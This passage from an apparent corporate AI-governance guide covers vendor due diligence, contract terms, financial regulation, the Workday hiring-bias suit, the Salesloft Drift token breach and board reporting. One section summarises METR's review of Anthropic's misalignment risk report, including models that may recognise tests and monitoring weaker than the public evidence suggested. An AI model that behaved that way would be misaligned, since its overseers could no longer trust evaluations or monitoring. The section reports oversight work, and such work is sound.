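| Software vendor | The chatbot's instructions, its search through the manuals, the choice of model | Direct |
| Foundation-model provider | Training, updates, retirement of old versions, rules on permitted uses | Usually none |
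| Cloud host | The servers, their location and their availability | Usually none |

Suppose a customer reports a smell of gas and a boiler maker's chatbot tells him to relight the boiler. The boiler maker may have supplied an outdated manual, the vendor's search may have picked the wrong page, or the model provider may have changed the model. The vendor may need the model provider's help to find the cause, and the boiler maker can't demand that help because it has no contract with the provider.

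The boiler maker can only ask the vendor to pass on what the vendor gets from its own suppliers. If the model provider gives the vendor 60 days' notice before retiring a version, and the vendor needs 45 days to switch, the boiler maker has 15 days left for its own tests. The AI Act has a similar gap. It requires providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build those models into their own AI systems. Here, that company is the software vendor, so the boiler maker has to ask the vendor for a copy.

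A chatbot that depends on more suppliers also fails more often. If the vendor, the model provider and the cloud host each keep their service running 99.9 per cent of the time and fail independently, the chatbot works 0.999³, or 99.7 per cent, of the time. That is about 26 hours of downtime a year, compared with about nine for a single service.

### Questionnaires and evidence

Many companies send vendors a long security questionnaire, and someone on the vendor's sales team pastes in standard answers. Nearly every vendor will say yes if asked whether it tests its AI for bias, so the company should ask which groups the vendor compared, on which version, and what the largest difference was. Those questions are harder to answer without having done the work. The company should also ask which foundation model the product uses, who hosts it, whether anyone trains on customers' data, and what has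 gone wrong in the past year. The "AI Card" in the MindForge handbook covers some of this. The vendor will probably answer more carefully if the company attaches the answers to the contract and has the vendor warrant that they are true.

The vendor will usually send documents as well, and a buyer can easily take one for proof of something it doesn't cover.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
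|---|---|---|
| Security certificate or audit report | An auditor examined the vendor's security controls | Whether the AI's answers are right |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The vendor has a management system for AI | Whether this product works |
| Model documentation | What the provider tested and which limits it admits | How the model performs inside the vendor's product, on the buyer's cases |
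| Outside test | Somebody other than the vendor obtained the result | Who paid, who chose the tests, and whether the version is still in use |
| Reference customer | The product works well enough for one company to recommend it | What dissatisfied customers would report |

Buyers usually don't read vendors' security reports closely enough. A SOC 2 report, common among American software vendors, comes in two types. In a type 1 report, the auditor assesses the design of the controls on a single date, while in a type 2 report the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period of months. Either type can leave out the vendor's subcontractors, including the company that runs the foundation model, and may list controls that the customer has to operate, such as removing the accounts of staff who leave, which a buyer that doesn't read the report may never set up.

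Model documentation typically gives scores on public tests, but a high score in mathematics is weak evidence that a model will handle warranty claims well. The limitations the provider admits are more useful. If the provider warns that the model is weaker in languages other than English, the boiler maker knows to test it on German complaints.

The vendor picks its reference customers, so a vendor with 40 customers, 15 of them unhappy, can still find three who will praise it. The buyer can ask to speak to a customer that left, and ask every reference for figures, such as how many of the product's decisions staff had to correct last month.

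### What METR found in Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models that other companies build into their products, published a *Risk Report* (August 2026) that contains far more than an ordinary software vendor will offer. One part argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, was low. It breaks the argument into numbered claims and has a section on limitations, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

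METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A customer who read only the public version would therefore have thought too highly of the monitoring.

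The review had its own limits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, in a review they call "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions after its feedback. But a buyer shown a favourable review written on these terms can't tell whether the vendor has blocked an unfavourable one.

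Customers do not necessarily learn more when reviewers get more access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other AI developers. METR was still able to disclose that the redactions existed and share its main conclusions about risk.

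METR has also repeatedly accepted Anthropic's conclusion while disputing the case for it. In May, METR (2026) agreed with the February edition that the risk from automated research was very low, but found the evidence presented inadequate. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. A purchasing department that records only that an outside reviewer agreed would miss both objections.

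For the boiler maker, the larger problem is that these documents cover catastrophes, not how often a chatbot built on Claude mishandles a report of a gas smell. They also go out of date quickly. The August report covered models as of 15 July, before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, and the first METR review of the report came out three months after that date.

### Testing a product from the outside

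The boiler maker can test the refund agent on old claims without knowing anything about its weights. The boiler maker should test the product as its own staff will configure it, because the vendor's demonstration may use a better model or cleaner data. It also needs permission, since some software terms forbid customers from running security tests or publishing results.

The credit model is harder to test because the boiler maker sees only a score. It can ask the credit bureau to score 5,000 of its loan applications from two years ago, using only the data available at the time, and compare the scores with who repaid. If borrowers with low scores defaulted barely more often than the others, the model is of little use to this lender, however well it works elsewhere. But the comparison covers only people who got a loan. Nobody knows whether the refused applicants would have repaid, so the test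 is weakest at detecting wrongful refusals.

Some vendors refuse any test before purchase. A company can then buy a short trial, limit the product to low-risk work, or choose another vendor. Even a bank may face this choice. The Consumer Bankers Association has complained about how little large AI vendors disclose.

### The terms that matter

Signed contracts are mostly confidential, which leaves vendors' published standard terms as the best guide to who tends to win. A mid-sized customer such as the boiler maker can expect roughly this:

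| Term | What to ask for | What the customer usually gets |
|---|---|---|
| Data use | No training on its data, and a fixed date for deletion | No training by default, with exceptions for feedback or "service improvement" |
| Model changes | 30 days' notice of any new model, with the old one available meanwhile | Notice when a version retires, but less often for smaller updates |
| Audit rights | Logs, test results and, for high-tier uses, an inspection | An annual report by the vendor's own auditor |
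| Incident notice | 24 hours, for harmful outputs as well as data leaks | Prompt notice of data leaks only |
| Subcontractors | A current list and the right to refuse a new one | A list, and the right to cancel if it objects |
| Liability | A cap of several years' fees, and a higher one for data leaks and discrimination | A cap of about one year's fees |
| Exit | Data and logs in a usable format, and help with the move | Its data for a few weeks, and help at an hourly rate |

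Customers get their best contract terms on data use, partly because a vendor that trained on its business customers' secrets would soon lose those customers. They also get fairly good terms on data leaks and subcontractors, partly because of the General Data Protection Regulation. It requires a vendor that processes personal data for a customer to report breaches to that customer without undue delay. If the customer has given general authorisation for subcontractors, the vendor must also announce new ones in advance. No similar general rule requires a vendor to report that its AI has started making mistakes, such as a refund agent misreading dates.

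Vendors resist liability terms most, because a faulty update can hit every customer on the same day. If a vendor with 2,000 customers accepted liability of €1 million to each, one bad release could cost it €2 billion.

Suppose the boiler maker pays €30,000 a year for its refund agent, and the vendor's liability is capped at that amount. If the agent wrongly pays out €72,000 over a weekend, as in the earlier example, the boiler maker bears at least €42,000 of the loss. A limit of €10,000 a day in its own payment system would have kept the total loss to €20,000, without the need for a lawyer or proof that the vendor was at fault.

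Companies that don't want to draft their own terms can borrow from the EU's model contractual clauses for AI, which are voluntary and meant for public bodies. A group of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission updated them in March 2025. The full version, for high-risk systems, commits the supplier to many of the AI Act's requirements, including those on risk management, data quality, documentation, logging and human oversight, and lets the buyer audit compliance. A light version covers other systems.

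The clauses leave out payment, intellectual property and liability, so a private buyer still has to negotiate the terms vendors resist most. They also suit a buyer with more power than the boiler maker. A city can put the clauses in a tender and exclude bidders who refuse, but a company that is one of many thousands of customers for an office suite has to accept the standard terms or go without, although it may still choose which features to switch on.

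### Rules for banks and drug makers

In June 2023 the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OCC issued joint guidance on banks' relationships with third parties. It covers planning, due diligence, contract negotiation, monitoring and termination. Under the guidance, a bank stays responsible for work it hands to others, and it should be strictest about critical activities, such as those where a vendor's failure could significantly affect customers or the bank's finances. A bank that cannot get the information or contract terms it asks for should understand what risk this leaves and consider whether it can accept or reduce that risk, or should look for another vendor.

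This guidance is not binding either, and the agencies didn't write it for AI. But it covers every kind of third-party relationship, and that includes buying a chatbot from a vendor, even though the 2026 model guidance excludes generative AI.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has been binding on banks, insurers, investment firms and most other regulated financial companies since 17 January 2025. It covers the digital services they buy, whether or not they use AI. A firm must keep a register of all its contracts for these services. Before signing a contract that supports a critical or important function, the firm must consider whether the vendor would be hard to replace and whether the firm already depends too much on that vendor.

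DORA also prescribes much of the contract. Every contract must state where the vendor processes data, how the firm gets its data back if the vendor becomes insolvent, and how the vendor will help in an incident. For critical or important functions, the firm also needs:

- measurable service levels;
- notice of developments that could seriously affect the service;
- rights of access, inspection and audit for itself and its supervisor;
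- an exit plan, with a transition period during which the vendor keeps providing the service.

A bank can therefore tell a vendor that it can't legally sign without audit rights, which is much more persuasive than stating a preference. The boiler maker lends money without a banking licence, so DORA generally doesn't apply to it. But a vendor with bank customers probably already has an addendum with these terms, and the boiler maker can ask for it too.

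European supervisors also oversee the most important suppliers directly. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 critical providers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It did not include specialised model developers such as OpenAI or Anthropic, so supervisors might oversee the cloud company that hosts a bank's chatbot but not the company that trained the model.

Drug makers are more used to inspecting their suppliers. Under the EU's manufacturing guidelines on computerised systems, they should use a risk assessment to decide whether to audit a software supplier, and should show inspectors the audit information on request. An auditor can visit the company that configured a vial-inspection system and read its test records. A visit to a foundation-model provider, if the provider allowed one, would reveal much less about how the model performs on vials.

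### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit in California may decide how far a vendor shares responsibility for its customers' decisions. In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, which makes personnel software, rather than the employers that had turned him down. He alleged that Workday's AI screening of job applicants discriminated by race, age and disability.

The court rejected Mobley's argument that Workday was an employment agency, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), a law firm's summary. But the court accepted that Workday could be an "agent" of its customers, because they had plausibly delegated to Workday their traditional task of rejecting and advancing candidates. In May 2025 the court provisionally let applicants aged 40 or over pursue the age claim together. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim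 Class Action* (2025) describes the bar for this as low. Mobley had to allege a unified policy, and the use of Workday's recommendation system was enough.

Workday also argued against the age claim in January 2026 by saying that the federal age discrimination act doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact, HR Dive reports. It cited two appeals courts that had agreed. In June the judge let claims under California law proceed even for applicants and jobs outside the state, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She also let a claim proceed that the software picks up indirect signs of disability, such as career gaps, but dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Workday calls the allegations false and says it rigorously tests its products for harm to protected groups.

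More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to refuse the wider classes the plaintiffs want, according to court filings reported in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The hearing is on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

Workday argues that it is a software vendor that made none of the disputed decisions, and that each employer switched on the features, configured them and chose whom to reject. If the court agrees, rejected applicants will have more reason to sue employers. Employers may still be liable if the court disagrees, because making an agent liable does not normally release the company that appointed it. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that since October a Connecticut law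 has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

The dispute also shows which records an employer needs. Workday argues that for most of the 15,000, there is no evidence that its AI features scored them. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday counts 112 employers in the plaintiffs' declarations that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. An employer can quickly answer that question for its own applicants if it logs when it turned a feature on and which applicants the feature ranked.

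Workday also points out that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages. An employer testing a screening tool for age bias has the same problem, so it has to collect ages or estimate them, for instance from graduation years, and keep them from recruiters. A vendor's general test can't replace the employer's own, because the employer's settings and applicants may differ from those in the vendor's test.

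### The Salesloft Drift breach

In August 2025 attackers used an AI chatbot's access rights to steal data from hundreds of companies, although the chatbot did not malfunction. The chatbot, Drift, belonged to the sales-software company Salesloft. Customers put it on their websites and connected it to Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. To connect the two, each customer gave Drift a token, a digital key that lets one program use another without a password.

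Between March and June, the attackers had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing program code. They then reached Drift's cloud systems and took the customers' tokens. From 8 August they used the tokens to copy records out of Salesforce accounts, and searched them for passwords and further keys. Google's security researchers estimated that the attack affected more than 700 organisations. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August.

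The internet-security company Cloudflare was one victim. The attackers copied the text of its customer support cases, in which Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens. It replaced the tokens and told customers to treat anything they had sent through the support system as compromised. The identity-software company Okta avoided a loss because it accepted connections to its Salesforce account only from approved internet addresses, which blocked the attackers when they tried to use a stolen token.

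To find this risk, a reviewer would have had to ask what Drift could read in Salesforce, whether it needed all of that access, and where it was allowed to connect from. Testing the chatbot's answers would not have revealed it. A strict incident clause wouldn't have helped much, because even if a contract had given Salesloft 24 hours to report a breach, those hours would usually have started only when Salesloft noticed it. The attackers had 12 days before the tokens stopped working. Okta's restriction was more useful because it worked without anyone having to notice the breach first.

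### Nine products on one model

Suppose the boiler maker's AI use grows until it buys 12 AI products from 12 vendors. The governance function asks each vendor which foundation model its product uses, and nine name the same one. An outage of that model, or a change in its provider's rules, would affect nine of the 12 products. The purchasing department could miss this risk because its list shows 12 separate vendors, none of which gets more than a fifth of the money.

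Concentration makes it more likely that many products will fail at once, though the average product is no less reliable. Suppose nine of the 12 products use one model, the other three each use a different one, and every model has a 2 per cent chance of a day-long outage in any month. The expected number of products that fail in a month is 12 × 0.02 = 0.24, the same as if all 12 used different models. But nine or more products would fail in the same month about once every 50 months, or roughly every four years, whereas with 12 independent models this would practically never happen.

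The difference matters because companies plan for failures one at a time. The boiler maker might have enough trained staff to do the work of two products by hand for a day, but if nine stop together, the same people have to answer customers, process claims and translate manuals at once. The company should decide beforehand which two or three products get staff first, starting with any that deal with safety or with households without heating.

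A policy change can last longer than an outage. If the model's provider banned its use in lending or doubled its price, for example, the vendors would pass the ban or the increase on to their customers, and they would all be looking for another model in the same month.

Spreading the products over several models also has drawbacks. Each additional model needs its own tests and may be less accurate. It may also run on the same cloud host as the first, so a failure there would stop both. For most of its products, the boiler maker can reasonably accept depending on one model and keep a manual fallback. For the few it cannot do without for a day, it can ask the vendor to support a second model and test that one as well, because an untested substitute may refuse valid claims from the moment it takes over.

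A customer can't see how many other companies depend on the same model. DORA's registers could show supervisors some of these dependencies, because firms must also list important subcontractors behind services that support critical or important functions. If a bank leaves the model provider off its register, supervisors get a less accurate count.

### Monitoring the vendor and leaving

Once the contract is signed, someone has to read the vendor's notices and audit reports. A notice of a new subcontractor may give the customer 30 days to object, but it often goes to the person who signed the contract, who may have left the company. The boiler maker should name a shared mailbox in each contract and have the owner of the use case check it. For high-tier uses, the owner should also compare each new audit report with the previous one. This can show that the vendor has dropped the AI product from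 the audit's scope, or that the auditor has recorded the same exception two years in a row.

The company should agree in advance what would make it leave the vendor, such as two serious incidents in a year, a refusal to provide logs after an incident, or a new model that fails its tests. Otherwise it will probably stay, because switching will seem like more trouble than tolerating one more failure.

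The boiler maker might need four months to replace the refund agent: one to choose a product, one to negotiate and test, and two for the pilot. If the vendor can end the contract with 30 days' notice, staff would have to settle claims by hand for about three months. The boiler maker should ask for at least four months' notice from the vendor and keep its own notice period short.

Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has generally let customers of cloud services, including much software that runs on a vendor's servers, start moving away from a vendor with no more than two months' notice and take their data with them. That data may not include everything that made the product useful. The boiler maker can export its claims and conversations, but the instructions that the vendor's consultants refined over two years may belong to the vendor, unless the contract gives it a copy. The boiler maker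 should keep the permanent set of test claims itself from the start, because it will need them to judge the next vendor's agent.

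## Reporting to the board

The boiler maker's governance function spends nearly 1,000 hours a year on reviews and tests. Its board might spend two hours a year on AI, 20 minutes at each of six meetings. The directors have no time to review individual systems, so they need to decide which facts to see and which decisions to make themselves.

### What a board can do

A board can set limits that management may not cross. Many boards adopt a risk appetite statement, which describes how much risk the company is willing to take. "A low appetite for AI risk" limits nothing, because most managers consider their own projects low-risk. The boiler maker's board could instead set two limits that an auditor can check:

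- no agent may make payments unless someone on duty can stop it within an hour, day or night;
- no high-tier use may run for more than 30 days on a version that the company has not tested.

The board can also keep a few approvals for itself. Approving all five high-tier uses would repeat the management committee's work with less information. It makes more sense to reserve decisions that could kill someone or ruin the company, such as whether to rely on the weld cameras and stop pressure-testing every boiler. *The AI reckoning* (Baig, Dave and colleagues, 2025), an article by the consulting firm McKinsey, suggests that the full board discuss large AI investments, that its committees handle risk frameworks and important vendor reviews, and that routine operational decisions stay off the agenda.

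The function may report to an executive whose projects it delays. If the board approves its budget separately, that executive can't quietly cut the function's only tester.

Asking questions takes a board the least effort. *AI’s Risk-Reward Reckoning Hits the Boardroom*, an article by the consulting firm Korn Ferry, describes a board that asked tougher questions after receiving upbeat papers about productivity gains and promising early results. "Who found the last incident?" is a good question because a manager can't easily answer it with a prepared slide.

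A quarterly report is too slow for serious incidents. Baig and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which incidents reach the board and how fast. At the boiler maker, for example, the chair could expect a call within 24 hours if an AI system may have injured someone, has harmed more than 100 customers or has broken one of the board's limits.

### Which committee should handle AI

At large American companies, the audit committee usually oversees AI, according to *Seven Questions Boards Should Ask After the 2026 Proxy Season*, an analysis by the accounting firm EY (Henderson and Smith, 2026). Audit committees are used to asking for evidence, and internal audit normally reports to them directly. But they already oversee the accounts and often cybersecurity, so AI may come up at the end of a long meeting.

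In *From Black Boxes to Boardrooms*, Maheshwari (2026) prefers that a bank's risk committee oversee AI, rather than its technology committee. He argues that AI can cause compliance failures, unfair outcomes and operational breakdowns across business lines, so a bank should govern it alongside credit and liquidity risk. This is a good argument for a bank, but many manufacturers have no risk committee.

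A technology committee has more time for the subject and probably more members who understand it. Henderson and Smith found one on 17 per cent of the boards in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, up from 10 per cent in 2018. The committee's weakness is that its members may also have urged management to adopt AI faster. If the full board keeps the subject, every director hears the same facts, but perhaps none will have studied them beforehand.

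Some companies divide the work between the full board and a committee. Visa's board oversees AI as a whole, while its audit and risk committee deals with the risks, according to Equilar's *Tracking AI Disclosures*. The same split would suit the boiler maker. Its audit committee could go through the quarterly report in detail, and the full board could set the limits and decide what to do when management breaks one.

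### The duty of oversight in Delaware

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts largely determine what US directors owe their shareholders. Under the Caremark doctrine, named after a 1996 decision, directors can be liable if they act in bad faith by failing to set up a reasonable system for information and reporting, or by setting one up and then consciously ignoring it. Even gross negligence is not enough, as the law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) points out. The judge who decided Caremark called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" to win on, according to *Duty of Oversight* (2026).

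In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), shareholders sued the directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell after a listeria outbreak killed three people. The board had no system for learning about food safety, the company's most important risk. The Delaware Supreme Court only allowed the suit to proceed. State of AI's *Board Fiduciary Duty in the AI Era* incorrectly describes the directors as found personally liable.

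The two Boeing cases show how a board's reporting system can matter in court. After the 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, a court let a shareholder suit against the directors proceed because the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and received no regular safety reports. Boeing settled, created a safety committee and put safety on the agenda of every board meeting. In January 2024, a door plug blew out of another 737 MAX in flight. Shareholders sued again, this time arguing that the directors had ignored warnings in their many safety reports.

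The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the claims in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (2026) on 13 August 2026. A warning counts against directors only if it reaches them, clearly signals illegality or imminent serious damage, and closely relates to the later harm. The directors must also have consciously ignored it. According to the law firm Debevoise's summary, *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), the judge refused to treat detailed reporting as evidence of disloyalty.

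Managers now have a weaker excuse for keeping a bad test result out of the board papers "for legal reasons". One drawback of the ruling is that a warning that never reaches the directors can't count against them. The executive who held it back may still be at risk, because Delaware's McDonald's decision extended the oversight duty to officers within their own areas (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

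By May 2026 no Delaware court had decided a Caremark claim about AI (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026, *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*). The nearest precedent for drug makers may be Teligent, a bankrupt pharmaceutical company. A court refused to dismiss claims that its former directors and officers had failed to set up oversight of compliance with FDA rules (Mondaq, *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case*). A drug maker could face a similar claim if its AI writes production records, but probably not if its AI only summarises meetings, because a failure there would hardly threaten the company.

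### The OCC's heightened standards

The OCC's 2014 guidelines on heightened standards contain more specific instructions for American banks with at least $50 billion in average total assets. A covered bank should have a written risk framework that sets out the duties of all three lines. Its board should approve the framework and the risk appetite statement, according to *OCC Proposes to Raise Threshold for Applying Guidelines Establishing Heightened Standards*, a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

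On 23 December 2025 the OCC proposed raising the threshold to $700 billion. That would cut the number of covered banks from 38 to eight, according to Orrick's *OCC moves to raise asset threshold for heightened oversight* (2026). The OCC could still apply the standards to a smaller bank, but only in extraordinary circumstances. It expects banks that are no longer covered to keep managing their risks well, in whatever way suits them.

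Comments closed on 2 March 2026. The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), which runs to 2 December, lists no final version, so the $50 billion threshold apparently still applies.

The OCC and the FDIC finalized a separate rule in August that raised the threshold for formal supervisory criticism, leaving banks with more of the responsibility for managing risk (Sanneh (2026), in *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks*). Directors learn about weak controls partly through this criticism, so if they receive less of it, they will depend more on what their own managers report.

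### How many boards oversee AI

Baig and colleagues report in a McKinsey article that only 39 per cent of Fortune 100 companies, the 100 largest in the US by revenue, disclosed any board oversight of AI, and that 66 per cent of directors said their boards had "limited to no knowledge or experience" with it. Both figures come up often.

The 39 per cent is McKinsey's own count, which the article dates to 2024 in the main text and to August 2025 in a footnote. The count is generous, because a company qualified if it had an ethics board or a single director with AI expertise.

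The 66 per cent appears to come from Deloitte. McKinsey cites both a Deloitte survey and one of its own in a footnote, but the number and wording match the Deloitte survey, which Marks, Abrash and Probst describe in *Governance of AI* (2025). Axios' *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* (2026) credits the figure to McKinsey's survey of directors. People who repeat the figure also tend to leave out that it was down from 79 per cent in Deloitte's previous survey, so boards had been learning.

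Baig and colleagues report that only about 15 per cent of boards receive AI metrics. That figure comes from a survey of private companies, so it is poor evidence about the Fortune 100.

Newer figures come from proxy statements, the documents that listed US companies send to shareholders before the annual vote. Cybersecurity Dive reports that EY reviewed 80 of the Fortune 100 in 2025 and found that 48 per cent named AI as part of the board's oversight, up from 16 per cent a year earlier. The share that had assigned AI to a committee rose from 11 to 40 per cent, and 21 per cent named the audit committee (Morrison (2025), in *Cybersecurity & AI Disclosure Practices & Trends*). *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* (2026), by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises shareholders on voting, found that 54 per cent of the S&P 100 disclosed board oversight of AI in their 2025 statements. Of those companies,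 63 per cent had assigned it to a committee and 37 per cent to the full board.

Smaller companies disclose board oversight of AI far less often. ISS's *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) found such disclosure at only 245 of 3,048 US companies, or 8 per cent. If 54 of those 245 belong to the S&P 100, the share among the rest is about 6 per cent. The share of boards that oversee AI is probably higher, since a board can do so without disclosing it, though a company can also add AI to a committee's charter and never discuss it.

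The figures for directors' AI expertise depend heavily on the definition. Henderson and Smith found that 37 per cent of S&P 500 companies cited AI experience for at least one director in 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2022. They also found that 5 per cent of all directors had such experience. The Conference Board, a business research group, found AI expertise among only 2.7 per cent of S&P 500 directors in 2025 (PR Newswire's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026)).

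Boards have about 11 directors each, so EY's figures imply that a board with any AI experience typically has one or two directors who have it. The others may defer to them. A director doesn't need to know how a language model works to ask whether anyone has tested the version now in use, so the whole board is worth briefing. Republic Services, an American waste company, scheduled an AI "deep dive" for its directors in 2026, according to Equilar's *Tracking AI Disclosures Across Corporate America*.

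### Activity, exposure and outcome

The numbers in a board report can measure what the governance function did, what could go wrong now, or what has gone wrong already.

| Type | Examples | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Staff trained, forms completed, committee meetings held | It can rise while the systems get more dangerous |
| Exposure | High-tier uses, agents with payment rights, share of uses untested since the last model change | It leaves out systems missing from the inventory |
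| Outcome | Incidents, who found them, time to stop, customers compensated | A low count may mean that nobody is looking |

Activity figures are the easiest to collect, because the function produces them itself. They are useful when they show a problem. If only 40 per cent of staff had completed their training, for example, the board would want to know why. Once the figure reaches 95 per cent, one line in the report is enough.

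Baig and colleagues suggest reporting override rates, the share of a system's decisions that people reverse, but the board can't interpret a falling rate without knowing the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. They also suggest reporting the results of backup drills, which are easier to interpret. If staff took six hours to stop an agent in a drill, they will probably need at least as long in a real emergency.

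Incident counts are small, so they vary a lot from quarter to quarter. If the boiler maker averages three incidents a quarter, it will have five or more in nearly one out of every five quarters by chance alone. A rise can also mean that detection has improved, so the share of incidents that staff found before a customer did is often more useful than the total. Managers have less reason to hide incidents if the board doesn't treat every increase as a failure.

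### Two reports on the same quarter

Here is how the boiler maker's governance function could describe an invented fourth quarter using almost nothing but activity figures.

> **AI governance report, fourth quarter. Status: green**
>
> - 94 per cent of staff have completed AI training (target: 90 per cent).
> - All 120 AI uses have an owner, a risk tier and a completed form.
> - The AI committee met three times and decided all 14 new proposals on time.
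> - All five high-tier uses passed their reviews before launch.
> - The refund agent settled 24,000 claims, and 99.5 per cent of them drew no complaint.
> - Staff have closed all three incidents.
>
> **Next quarter:** refresher training and an updated AI policy.
>
> **Board action:** none.

A report on exposure and outcomes in the same quarter could read like this.

> **AI risk report, fourth quarter:** Management has broken both of the board's limits. The refund agent can pay out €30,000 a day, and from Friday evening to Monday morning nobody on duty can stop it. The board's limit is one hour. Two of the five high-tier uses, the chatbot and the credit model, have run for more than 30 days on untested versions, and the company's only tester has no time before March. After a vendor update, the refund agent wrongly refused 212 customers' claims over one weekend, and 38 of those customers had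 no heating. The nightly test missed the fault, a customer reported it, and staff stopped the agent after 62 hours. The company has compensated 140 of the customers and has not yet reached the other 72. Customers found two of the quarter's three incidents, and staff found one. The board needs to choose one of three options today. It can (A) pay €60,000 for a year of weekend cover and for outside tests this month, which the head of AI governance recommends; (B) switch the agent off at weekends and have staff replace the chatbot and assess loans without the score until March, which will make customers wait longer; or (C) accept both breaches until March and record the reasons in the minutes.

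Every line of the activity report is true. The high-tier uses passed their reviews, but two have since changed. Staff closed the incident about the refused claims once the agent was working again, although 72 customers were still waiting for compensation. The 99.5 per cent figure corresponds to 120 complaints, and many customers whose claims the agent wrongly refused may never have complained.

The risk report takes more work than the activity report because somebody has to record when each fault began, search for the customers it affected and keep track of model versions. It also opens the head of AI governance to blame, because his nightly test missed the fault. If the board does blame him, it will probably get the activity report next time.

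The chief executive could approve the €60,000 alone, but the decision still belongs to the board because option C would suspend limits that the board set. If management could grant itself exceptions, those limits would be only advisory.

### Bad news on its way up

Reports usually get milder as they rise through a company. Suppose the tester writes, "Nobody can stop the refund agent at weekends." The head of the function wants to stay on good terms with customer service, so he changes this to "weekend cover needs improvement". The executive above him writes "resilience work is under way", and the board sees a green rating. Nobody has lied, and each person could defend their change.

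If warnings pass through three people on the way to the board, and each person independently passes on 80% of them intact, about half reach the board intact (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

The board can shorten the reporting chain between itself and the people who test the AI. Its audit committee can meet the head of AI governance without the chief executive present, and the board's report can include the tester's original wording next to management's summary. Baig and colleagues also want directors to talk regularly to the executives who put AI into operations. That helps, but those executives have projects to defend, so directors should also hear from a tester or an internal auditor.

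Fixed definitions make it harder to soften bad news in a board report. If "red" means that management has broken a board limit, nobody can change the refund agent's status to green by describing the breach more gently. People can still dispute when the 30 days began, so the inventory should record the date of each model change.

According to CLS Blue Sky Blog, companies increasingly use AI to monitor compliance and spot anomalies. This adds another place where a warning can get lost. If the boiler maker used a language model to summarise incidents for the board, that would be a separate use case, and the reviewers could test it by checking how often its summaries leave out the worst incident.

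### Overstated claims in public

Companies also describe their AI to investors and customers, and some describe it too favourably. The American company Presto Automation sold restaurants a voice system that took drive-through orders. In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, found that Presto had misled investors. The company had claimed that its system eliminated the need for people to take orders, but the vast majority of orders required human help. For a time, it had also failed to disclose that another company owned the speech recognition technology.

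The SEC also found that Presto lacked adequate procedures for checking its disclosures. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings, and the SEC imposed no fine, partly because of the company's poor finances. State of AI calls the case "AI-washing", which means overstating what a company does with AI.

Presto, a vendor, exaggerated how little its system needed people. A company that deploys AI may be more tempted to exaggerate how closely people supervise it. The boiler maker's website might promise that "our staff check every refund", although a person signs only those above €200. In *Operational AI Washing*, the law firm Akerman connects misleading claims about AI with directors' duty of oversight under Caremark.

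General warnings are safer to publish but prove little, because a company can copy one from a competitor without having any controls. The share of S&P 500 companies that disclosed AI as a risk rose from 12 per cent in 2023 to 83 per cent in 2025, according to the Conference Board.

Before the boiler maker publishes a sentence about its AI, someone should compare it with the inventory and the latest test results. Outsiders may check it too. Henderson and Smith report that investors now use AI to compare companies' disclosures with job advertisements and employee reviews. If the boiler maker said that people check all 24,000 of the agent's claims each quarter, and an investor found that it employed two reviewers, the investor could work out that the reviewers had less than three minutes for each claim.

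## Whether these functions reduce harm

The boiler maker now has owners for its AI systems, an inventory, risk tiers, tests and a board report, and it pays at least one specialist to maintain them. It still doesn't know whether its customers are safer as a result. Hardly anyone has measured the effects of AI governance, so much of the argument rests on research into older rules about discrimination, privacy, pollution and workplace safety. Some of that research suggests that companies produce documents but change little. Other studies found that internal staff and compulsory planning changed companies' behavior.

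### Symbolic compliance

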